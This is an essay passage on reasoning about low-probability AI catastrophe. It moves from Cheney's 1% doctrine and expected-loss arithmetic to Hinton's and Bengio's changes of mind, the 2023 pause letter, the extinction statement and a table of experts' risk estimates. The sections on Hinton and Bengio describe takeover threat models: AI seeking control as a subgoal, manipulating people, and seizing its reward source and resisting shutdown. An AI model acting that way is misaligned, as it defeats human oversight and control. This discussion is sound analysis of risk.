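The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron traced the consequences of Cheney's 1% rule in the London Review of Books in 2008. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is hidden. Under Cheney's rule, a 1% chance that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows where it is would be enough to justify torture. Waldron also described how the American authorities came to suspect that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in the pixels of digital pictures, and repeatedly sent soldiers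 to Grand Central Station in New York in 2003. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

The rule's reputation suffered most from the invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. A reader of Waldron's essay wrote to the magazine that "Zero Per Cent Doctrine" would be a better name, since people who wanted to attack somebody hardly needed a hypothesis. Waldron thought that only some officials had wanted the war for other reasons, and that few of those who sincerely feared Iraqi weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in three or one in five. The doctrine therefore can't explain the war on its own, though officials could have used it to avoid considering the harm an invasion would do.

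Some people whose politics were very different from Cheney's liked his reasoning. Thomas Friedman argued in a December 2009 New York Times column, *Going Cheney on Climate*, that a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe was a reason to buy insurance. Insurance is a much milder idea than Cheney's, because a homeowner who insures against fire pays a premium that reflects the odds and doesn't act as if a fire were certain.

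### Ford's version

Ford founded a small software company in Silicon Valley before he began writing about automation. His book *Rise of the Robots* (2015) is mostly about jobs, but in a chapter on superintelligence he wrote that it seemed wise to apply "something like" Cheney's doctrine to advanced AI. He thought the odds might be very low, at least in the foreseeable future, but that "the implications are so dramatic that it should be taken seriously".

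Ford was more dismissive in a National Geographic interview that June. When Worrall (2015), in *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, asked him about Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, Ford called it "definitely science fiction". He allowed that Hawking and Musk might have a point in the very long term, but people who worked in AI had given him the impression that nobody was anywhere near building such a thing.

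The two remarks are compatible. Ford was skeptical about the timing, and he endorsed the concern only mildly, by saying that the subject deserved attention. The Economist had taken much the same position in its 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which considered the arrival of a second intelligent species important enough to "deserve hard thinking, even if the prospect seems remote".

Ford borrowed the doctrine's name and its idea that a disaster should not be ignored just because it is unlikely. He did not repeat Cheney's notorious instruction to treat an unlikely threat as certain, and he did not say in the passage that governments should make whatever sacrifice is needed to prevent an AI catastrophe.

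In *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available* (2026), Ford announced a version for 2 June 2026 with extensive updates on generative AI, robotics and their effects on jobs and the economy. He did not mention superintelligence in the announcement. But in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published in In These Times in August, he reported that many top experts think the industry might reach AGI within about five years, and that many people in the field already expect superintelligence soon.

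He was describing other people's forecasts in an article about employment, and predicting AGI is not the same as predicting disaster. Even so, Ford believed the odds were low because of what AI specialists told him in 2015, and many of them now say something quite different. His reason for that belief is now much weaker, so his conclusion that the subject deserves attention depends less on the doctrine than it did.

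### The arithmetic of the two rules

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A measure against a catastrophe usually removes only part of the risk, so its benefit is only part of the expected loss. By this reasoning, a government should act when:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that probability which the measure removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. C is the full cost of the measure, including any benefits that people give up. Cheney's rule puts 1 in place of p, which leaves:

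r × L > C

In an invented example, L is 8 billion lives, p is 1%, and a safety measure would remove 1% of the risk. The measure would also slow medical research, so 1 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. The expected benefit is 1% of 1% of 8 billion, or 800,000 lives. That is fewer than the 1 million lost, so the government should reject the measure. Under Cheney's rule, the benefit is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million lives, so the government should accept the measure.

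The answer from expected loss changes with the probability, and the answer from Cheney's rule does not:

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Expected loss | Cheney's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,000 | Reject | No instruction |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | Reject | No instruction |
| 1% | 800,000 | Reject | Accept |
| 10% | 8 million | Accept | Accept |

The measure breaks even when p = C / (r × L), which is 1.25% here. By this test, officials who put the risk at 2% and 50% would both support the measure, but one who put it at 1% would oppose it.

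Cheney gave no instruction for probabilities below 1%, which creates a strange jump. If officials multiply the 8 billion lives at stake by the probability of losing them, a 0.9% risk counts as 72 million lives and a 1% risk as 80 million. If they then apply his rule, they treat the 1% risk as a certainty and count all 8 billion. They would have a strong reason to argue over a tenth of a percentage point, a difference nobody can measure.

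Ford's advice to take the subject seriously is much cheaper to follow. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly 10 million dollars, so a 1-billion-dollar research programme is worth funding if it prevents more than 100 deaths in expectation. With about 8 billion people alive, it would do that by lowering the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 80 million. Even a person who put the risk at 0.01% could support it.

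That comparison makes the programme look too good, because the money might do more good elsewhere. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. At 5,000 dollars a life, the same billion dollars would save 200,000 people. To do better, the research would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 40,000, which is a quarter of one percent of the danger if the risk is 1%. Some research might well achieve that, but the case for funding it is no longer automatic.

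People often argue about p and forget r and C. Musk, for example, told the editor of The Economist in July 2026 that the risk was still not zero but that nobody could stop the momentum of AI. He thought it would probably be wrong to press a button that stopped development, even if one existed. A year earlier he had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20%, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»* ("What about the shortage of resources?").

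If no available policy would work, r is close to zero and there is no reason to adopt one, even if the risk is 20%. The button works by assumption, so using it to remove a 10% risk would save 800 million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts that figure but would not press the button must expect enormous benefits from AI or reject this way of making decisions.

### Sunstein on the cost of precautions

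In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the book Waldron was reviewing, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated Cheney's rule as one of a family of precautionary principles. These tell people to concentrate on the worst outcome instead of weighing all the outcomes by their probability. Under a mild version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. People who reason from expected loss can accept that version. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

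Sunstein objected, as Waldron explained in the London Review of Books, that such rules pay too little attention to the harms that precautions do, which he called "substitute risks". Restrictions on genetically modified crops may cause hunger that hardier crops would have prevented. While regulators test a new drug for rare side effects, patients go on dying of the disease it treats. Waldron added the example of the Iraq war, which was meant to remove a possible danger and killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

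The problem is worse when building AI and not building it could each lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. Under Cheney's rule, governments should treat that as certain and stop building it. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that, without advanced AI, people will fail to stop an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Governments should then treat that as certain too and build AI as fast as they can. Bostrom has argued that superintelligence could reduce the risks from other dangerous technologies. Cheney's rule requires governments to do both, whereas calculating expected loss at least allows them to compare the two dangers.

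Endorsers can reply that the losses from caution are usually recoverable, while extinction is permanent. If governments slow AI down by five years and later learn that it was safe, the new medicines still arrive. Sunstein accepts much of this argument. The same book defends narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, including that it can be worth accepting some losses to keep options open while people learn more.

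The reply has a limit, because the deaths of patients during those five years are irreversible too. Extinction would be a larger loss, however, and would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

Waldron had a different objection, that Sunstein said too little about who pays and who benefits. Sunstein was inclined to value a life by what people would pay to avoid a risk of losing it. Poor people have less money to pay, so this method gives their lives a lower value. Sunstein also mentioned, but barely developed, the idea that countries that emit greenhouse gases are wronging other countries and owe them compensation.

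That idea matters for AI because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and may gain little from its success. The formula above gives equal weight to a death from a delayed medicine and a death caused by a company's AI system. Many people think endangering others is worse than being slow to help them, so they could reasonably demand more caution than the formula implies, without any special rule about 1%.

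### Pascal's mugging

Another criticism accepts the arithmetic of expected loss but argues that it can be exploited. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky described a finite version in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue for the philosophy journal Analysis in 2009.

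In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway and promises to come back the next day with a larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer and claims he can deliver it by magic. However small a probability Pascal gives to the story, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he gives up the wallet.

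Some people suspect that the case for AI risk is a Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a loss so large that the listener must act however weak the evidence is. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of comparison in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He argued that Pascal's reasoning fails because the probability is minute, not because the stakes are large, and that people had begun to dismiss any argument with large stakes. A 1% chance is not minute, and homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

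That answers the objection for p, but the decision depends on p × r. In the invented example, the measure reduces the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10,000. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it. The measure is at that threshold. A single researcher who removes one millionth of a 1% risk changes the probability by 1 in 100 million, which is far below it.

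But Buffon's threshold would also rule out many sensible precautions. Wearing a seat belt on one short drive lowers a person's chance of death by much less than 1 in 10,000, yet if everyone ignored that benefit on every drive, many people would die avoidably. A skeptic can answer that seat belts save lives because their small benefits add up over billions of drives. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a measure that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly make no difference. How much weight this reply deserves is a central question, and philosophers still disagree about whether to ignore very small probabilities.

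The comparison with the mugger becomes much more serious when endorsers count future generations. Bostrom supposed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, that is 10 million billion lives. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

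With stakes that large, almost any measure passes the test, even if it places a very heavy burden on people alive now. Cheney made such burdens irrelevant by treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty. An endorser who counts every possible future person in the loss can reach nearly the same result without exaggerating the probability.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, makes a case for preventing catastrophes that does not depend on counting future people. Both are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. But they think a longtermist argument of Bostrom's kind would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could impose. They instead use the cost-benefit analysis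 that governments already apply to road safety and pollution, and argue that it supports spending far more than governments now do on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

Suppose the US government counts only the 330 million people in the country. A measure that removes 1% of a 1% risk lowers each person's chance of death by 1 in 10,000. If preventing a death is worth 10 million dollars, that reduction is worth 1,000 dollars a person, or 330 billion dollars in total. The calculation supports a very large programme even though it ignores foreigners and future generations.

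Shulman and Thornley's approach also limits spending, which Cheney's rule does not do in practice. If the government treated the catastrophe as certain, the same measure would be worth $33 trillion, or about as much as the United States produces in a year. If it put the probability at 0.01%, the measure would be worth $3.3 billion. The approach therefore gives someone with a fairly low estimate a reason to support precautions, which is what Ford wanted from the doctrine, and it allows voters to debate how much to spend.

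The approach also depends on inputs that may be wrong. Economists derive the 10 million dollars mainly from choices people make about small risks, such as demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs. That figure may be too low for the death of everyone at once, which many people would consider worse than the same number of separate deaths. A more basic difficulty is that the answer is proportional to p, which somebody has to estimate.

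### Can anyone know the probability?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI reliably enough to guide policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways of estimating a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do. They can also derive the figure from a well-tested theory or rely on personal judgement. No similar events or tested theory exist for extinction by AI, so the published figures are all judgements.

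Alexei Lukatsky, a Russian security consultant, made the same point when RTVI asked him about Musk's estimate of 10 to 20%. He accepted that a catastrophe was possible but called the figure a subjective probability, since nobody has a set of 100 earlier civilizations that built AGI, of which, say, 17 perished.

Subjective probabilities can still be accurate, and superforecasters' often have been. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with very rare events. The usual method of scoring forecasts supports them. It penalises forecasters by the square of their error, so someone who states a probability of q when the true one is p receives a penalty that is, on average, (q − p)² higher than if they had stated p. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01 to the penalty, while saying 1% when the truth is 0.01% adds about 0.0001. A forecaster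 could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold with little effect on their score, yet in the example above that exaggeration would raise the figure from 8,000 lives to 800,000.

An estimate of 1% can be unreliable because people often use the figure to mean "unlikely". When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction by AI, those who saw examples of other rare events and answered in odds gave far lower figures than those who answered in percentages. Someone who says 1% may never have considered whether they mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

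Narayanan and Kapoor also object that in a liberal democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They argue that a probability estimate based on a few experts' intuition is not such a reason, especially when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls more on some groups than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would especially hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on open models.

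One reply is that governments can't avoid the question by declining to state a number. A government that rejects the measure in the invented example is acting as if the risk were below 1.25%, even if nobody has written that down. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) similarly defends putting numbers on one-off events, since people who refuse still have to express how likely they think something is. Words such as "unlikely" are no better founded than percentages, and they are harder to check.

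That reply shows that some judgement of probability is unavoidable, but not that any particular estimate is good enough to justify a particular law. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, an approach they later developed in "AI as Normal Technology".

The table above shows roughly how far that advice goes. If reasonable estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, a measure that removes 1% of the risk saves between 8,000 and 8 million lives in expectation. A government can adopt the measure without settling the dispute if it would cause fewer than 8,000 deaths, and can reject it if it would cause more than 8 million. Safety research, accident reporting and outside testing of new models probably belong in the first group, because they cost little and would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity. A long halt to AI development would remove much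 more of the risk but also cost much more, so whether it is worthwhile could depend heavily on the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is serious for policies like that, and calling the risk "1 percent" doesn't answer it.

### Endorsers who put the risk far above 1%

Many endorsers would say that the doctrine misrepresents them because they don't think the risk is that small. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, and some estimates are much higher. Sunstein noticed a similar mismatch in the debate about climate change, where Al Gore could be understood as making Cheney's kind of argument, although Gore believed the chance of disaster was well over 1%.

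Someone who accepts an estimate like Ord's does not need a special rule for unlikely catastrophes, just as most people would not need one to refuse to board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing. Presenting the catastrophe as unlikely may even weaken the case for concern, since it invites comparison with Pascal's mugger and suggests that endorsers privately expect everything to be fine.

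But the higher figure can't serve Ford's purpose, which was to give people who thought the danger remote, himself included, a reason for concern. An endorser who tells them the real probability is 10% is asking them to change their estimate, and that requires evidence for the four steps of the existential-risk argument. LeCun disputes several of those steps, and multiplying his estimate of effectively zero by 8 billion lives gives him no reason to revise it.

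## Leading scientists and company heads endorse the concern, 2022 to 2024

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became much more worried about AI in 2023, and neither relied on a special rule about unlikely catastrophes. Both had signed the mild open letter of 2015, but they had thought that machines more intelligent than people were probably decades away. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Critics could no longer describe most of the worried people as outsiders to AI, as they could in 2015.

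### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton left Google in early May 2023. He gave his age, 75, as one reason, but he also wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He told Wired he had been shaken when Google's language model PaLM explained why a joke he had just made up was funny, because he had been telling people for years that this would take a long time.

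Hinton's main argument is about how machines learn. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Training changes the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, he explained why he had changed his mind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reproduces his summary.

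He compared analog and digital machines that learn. An analog machine could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, much as a brain does. But its knowledge would work only on that hardware and would be lost with it. Another machine could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which is slow. A digital machine uses far more energy, but the same weights work on any suitable computer, so its knowledge can outlast the hardware and many identical copies can learn at once.

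Suppose that n copies start with the same weights and each studies different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights, and the developers average the changes:

new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change n) / n

Every copy then adopts the new weights and so learns from data that only the others have seen. If 1,000 copies each read 1,000 different books, every copy ends up having learned something from all million books. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a change that stores a fact in one brain wouldn't store it in another. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the summary of a talk at MIT that November, Hinton (2023) gave this sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

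Companies already share knowledge this way when they train large models, splitting the data among many processors and combining the results. Hinton's argument therefore supports the first step of the existential-risk argument, that machines may come to exceed human ability. It doesn't show how soon that might happen. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a chatbot needs, so a system can know far more than a person and still be worse at learning from a few examples or handling something new.

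Hinton's forecasts shortened by decades. In March 2023 he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less, according to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. He wouldn't completely rule out five years. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him recalling a slightly different earlier estimate, that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years, Analytics India Magazine reported. By 2025 he thought AGI could arrive in ten years or less, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

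A more intelligent machine isn't necessarily hostile, so Hinton gave a further argument for the danger at a conference two days after the New York Times reported his departure. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton expected developers to let AI systems create their own sub-goals, and that he thought a system would quickly realize that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Hinton also said that keeping such a system away from machinery might not help, because a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could learn to manipulate people into pulling the levers for it.

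Hinton was nevertheless unsure that a superintelligence would want control. In the November summary, he partly agreed with LeCun's point about evolved drives and thought that digital minds should be less prone to wars because they did not evolve. But he thought that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that did want to take over. He concluded that the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that such systems never want to take over. His position depends more on his belief that nobody knows how to rule out disaster than on a confident prediction of one. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that when CBS asked him in March whether AI could wipe out humanity, he would only say that it was "not inconceivable".

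He had no remedy. He told the conference that stopping development might be rational, but that competition between companies and countries made it unlikely. He took some hope from the thought that an AI takeover would be bad for everyone, which would give rivals a reason to cooperate.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio described how he changed his mind about the risk in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay on his website. He had known about the arguments for years but had not taken them seriously, because he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. When ChatGPT appeared, he at first focused mostly on its mistakes. Over the following months he came to think that human-level AI might be only five to twenty years away. He also suspected that he had been avoiding the subject, since researchers don't like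 to think that their life's work could do great harm.

In *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, published that May, he had set out the argument itself:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because computers also have advantages such as larger memories and faster communication.
3. Somebody could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
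4. Such a system could be catastrophic if its goals did not include the well-being of humanity.

Hinton's point about copies supports the second step. Bengio gave more attention than Hinton to how a system might get bad goals. For example, a person who wanted to cause mass death could give a powerful system that goal. LeCun had doubted that anyone would build in a desire for domination. Most developers wouldn't, but Bengio's argument requires only one person who would. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because the system would be doing what its user intended.

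Bengio also described systems that acquire dangerous goals by accident. A system trained by reward might discover that it could get the maximum reward forever by taking control of whatever delivers the reward. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off or taking back control.

Bengio thought that the danger came mainly from combining great intelligence with goals and the freedom to act. In another essay that May, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, he proposed building systems that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Such systems would lack much of what customers want from AI, and a careless user could still connect one to a program that acts on its answers. Bengio accepted that the proposal would need laws and enforcement as well as technical work.

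### The pause letter of March 2023

Bengio had already helped with a more public warning, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2015 letter and the Asilomar conference. The institute's staff wrote the new letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when asked to sign.

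The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. Since nobody can measure a system's power before training it, the institute suggested estimating it from the amount of computation in the training run.

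The letter gave several reasons for stopping. It asked whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, to automate away all jobs, to develop minds that might replace humanity, or to risk losing control of civilization. Only the last two are about existential risk. The footnotes are similarly mixed, citing Bostrom and Carlsmith but also Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who had written about the harms language models already cause.

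The letter also quoted OpenAI to support its case. OpenAI had written in February that "at some point" it might be important to get an independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast the computing power used to train them grows. The letter stated, "We agree. That point is now."

Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield signed the letter, along with Bengio and Russell. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI among the first 1,125 signatories. The letter leaked before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names. The institute then improved its checks, and by the end of March it claimed the support of more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives.

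The number of people who signed the letter is uncertain. Two MIT students who studied the signatories put it at over 50,000 within two months. But *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), an anniversary article by one of the institute's founders, gives a figure of more than 30,000, and the letter's own page later showed 31,810. The higher figure may include unverified signatures.

Hinton did not sign. He told CNN that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). Bill Gates also declined, because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. No major laboratory announced a pause.

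### Why experts signed it

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) investigated what the less famous signatories believed. They wrote to 143 people: the first 100 whose email addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Thirty-seven (26%) replied. The students interviewed 21 of them and sent questionnaires to people who had no time to talk. They let participants approve how the paper presented their views. The paper was written for a course and was not peer-reviewed.

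Almost none of the participants had signed with much hope of getting a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Others thought that the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. They signed because they wanted to slow a reckless race, and they hoped to reach three audiences:

- Some thought that the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down without appearing weak.
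- Some wanted politicians to start regulating.
- Some wanted the public to pay attention.

A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter describe. They talked more about false information, fraud, lost jobs, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us" but did not say whether it might come later.

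A few people were very worried about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. This is close to Cheney's rule, since Koppel thought no benefit could justify a risk of 1% or more.

Two other participants were harder to classify because they accepted part of the existential-risk argument, but much of their worry was about present-day misuse. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, brought up Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics in South Africa, feared that with AI people might have "one shot at getting something right".

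The study is good evidence that people could sign the pause letter without fearing extinction, but it can't show how common that fear was. Its sample is small and includes many people from MIT, and the paper gives no count to support the phrase "large majority". In a shorter version for Communications of the ACM, the students wrote more cautiously that many participants were not "primarily concerned" about existential risk. People can have a different main concern and still think extinction is possible. Those who signed because they worried about propaganda or jobs were also responding to the letter's argument, since it mentions both.

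### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute asked for a specific action and gave many reasons for it, the Center for AI Safety issued a statement about a single danger, extinction. The center compared this danger with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for any specific action.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The 22 words were meant to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers or what to do about them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Hendrycks also wanted to correct the belief that there were only a handful of "doomers". He said many people in the industry shared the concern privately, and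 he described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

That purpose explains why the center cared so much about who signed. If researchers keep quiet because each thinks the others would laugh, a public list can change what they are willing to say without giving them any new evidence about AI. So the sudden appearance of so many names in May 2023 exaggerates how many people had just changed their minds.

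The center first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the companies, where employees began to sign. To avoid the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including over 100 professors of AI. They fall into four rough groups:

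- **Academic researchers.** Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Barto, Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng from China.
- **Company heads.** Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI.
- **Company scientists and executives.** Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Shane Legg and David Silver of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott of Microsoft.
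- **Other public figures.** Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

One notable signatory was Horvitz, who had convened the skeptical AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. He didn't have to expect an intelligence explosion to sign the statement, but he now agreed that the risk of extinction belonged on the agenda. Gates and Hinton, who had refused to sign the pause letter, also signed this statement, which did not mention stopping AI development.

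Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did anyone else in Meta's leadership. Meta was building similar systems with researchers trained in the same methods, so its absence is easier to explain by who was in charge than by the technology. The views of a few leaders may therefore have had a large effect on which companies appeared on the list.

### Why the company heads kept building

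Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were warning about a technology that their own companies were racing to develop. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that critics accused prominent signatories of both texts of trying to shut out competitors. The executives gave other reasons for their warnings, which deserve to be judged separately from their motives.

Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he, Musk and others announced OpenAI. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He supported government licences for the most powerful models and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

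Altman defended building them anyway in two texts. *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, argued that releasing gradually better systems gives people and institutions time to adapt. He also thought that waiting could make progress more abrupt. If companies stopped improving AI while computer chips kept getting cheaper, a later breakthrough could use all the new hardware at once, and capability might jump before anyone could react. *Governance of Superintelligence*, which he wrote that May with Sutskever and Greg Brockman, added that the benefits would be enormous and that stopping would require something like worldwide surveillance, which might still fail.

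ChatGPT's success led AI companies to spend far more on hardware, so releasing it helped create the abundance that Altman feared. This weakens the argument about hardware, which depends on the supply of chips growing at much the same rate whatever the companies do.

DeepMind's AlphaFold system had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, and Hassabis expected later systems to help cure diseases and develop clean energy. He also told Time he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", and compared careless developers to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. In the Guardian in October 2023, he said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay.

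In a 2022 interview on DeepMind's podcast, he had imagined that developers would slow down as they approached AGI and bring in the best scientists to study the systems in detail. That plan works only if the leading developers are able to slow down. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and Google responded by speeding up its own releases.

Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the company published in March 2023, argues that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. It also argues that a company with such a model can influence its rivals and the government. The company acknowledged that its work might speed up the AI race. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he concentrated on the risks because they were what stood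 between humanity and a very good future.

His case for research access is partly persuasive, because somebody has to test advanced models and outsiders can't do that without access to them. But the case supports building a model to study more clearly than it supports selling it. Anthropic needed the income from sales to pay for the next model, so its safety argument depended on the company taking part in the competition it worried about.

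Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he set up a new AI company, xAI. When he presented the company to the public in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but he thought this was unrealistic and wanted to build a good one himself instead. His system would try above all to understand the universe, and he reasoned that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is an unusual answer to the alignment problem, and a weak one, because biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. By July 2026 he doubted that pausing would be right even if it were possible.

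All four men believed that somebody else would build the technology if they did not. That belief can justify taking part only if a more careful company replaces a less careful one or makes it behave better. If the careful company is just one more competitor, it speeds up the race. The industry's history gives some reason to fear the second outcome. By 2023 there were four rivals, three of them founded by people who wanted a safer alternative. Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, Amodei founded Anthropic after losing confidence in OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI because he distrusted them all.

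### Individual estimates

Some endorsers have also given a P(doom). In the table, "history" marks figures from before 2025 and figures that the speaker has since replaced. "Latest" marks the most recent known statement.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event and time span | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | 5% to 50% | Extinction within about a year of human-level AI | History |
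| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | History |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic"; no end date | History |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, including misuse and war; no end date | History |
| Dan Hendrycks | December 2023 | Over 80% | Event and time span not defined | History |
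| Demis Hassabis | February 2024 | Above zero | Event and time span not defined | History |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity; no end date | History |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Extinction within 30 years | History |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI takes control; no end date | Latest |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI destroys humanity; no end date | History |
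| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no end date | Latest |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | Above zero | Event and time span not defined | Latest |
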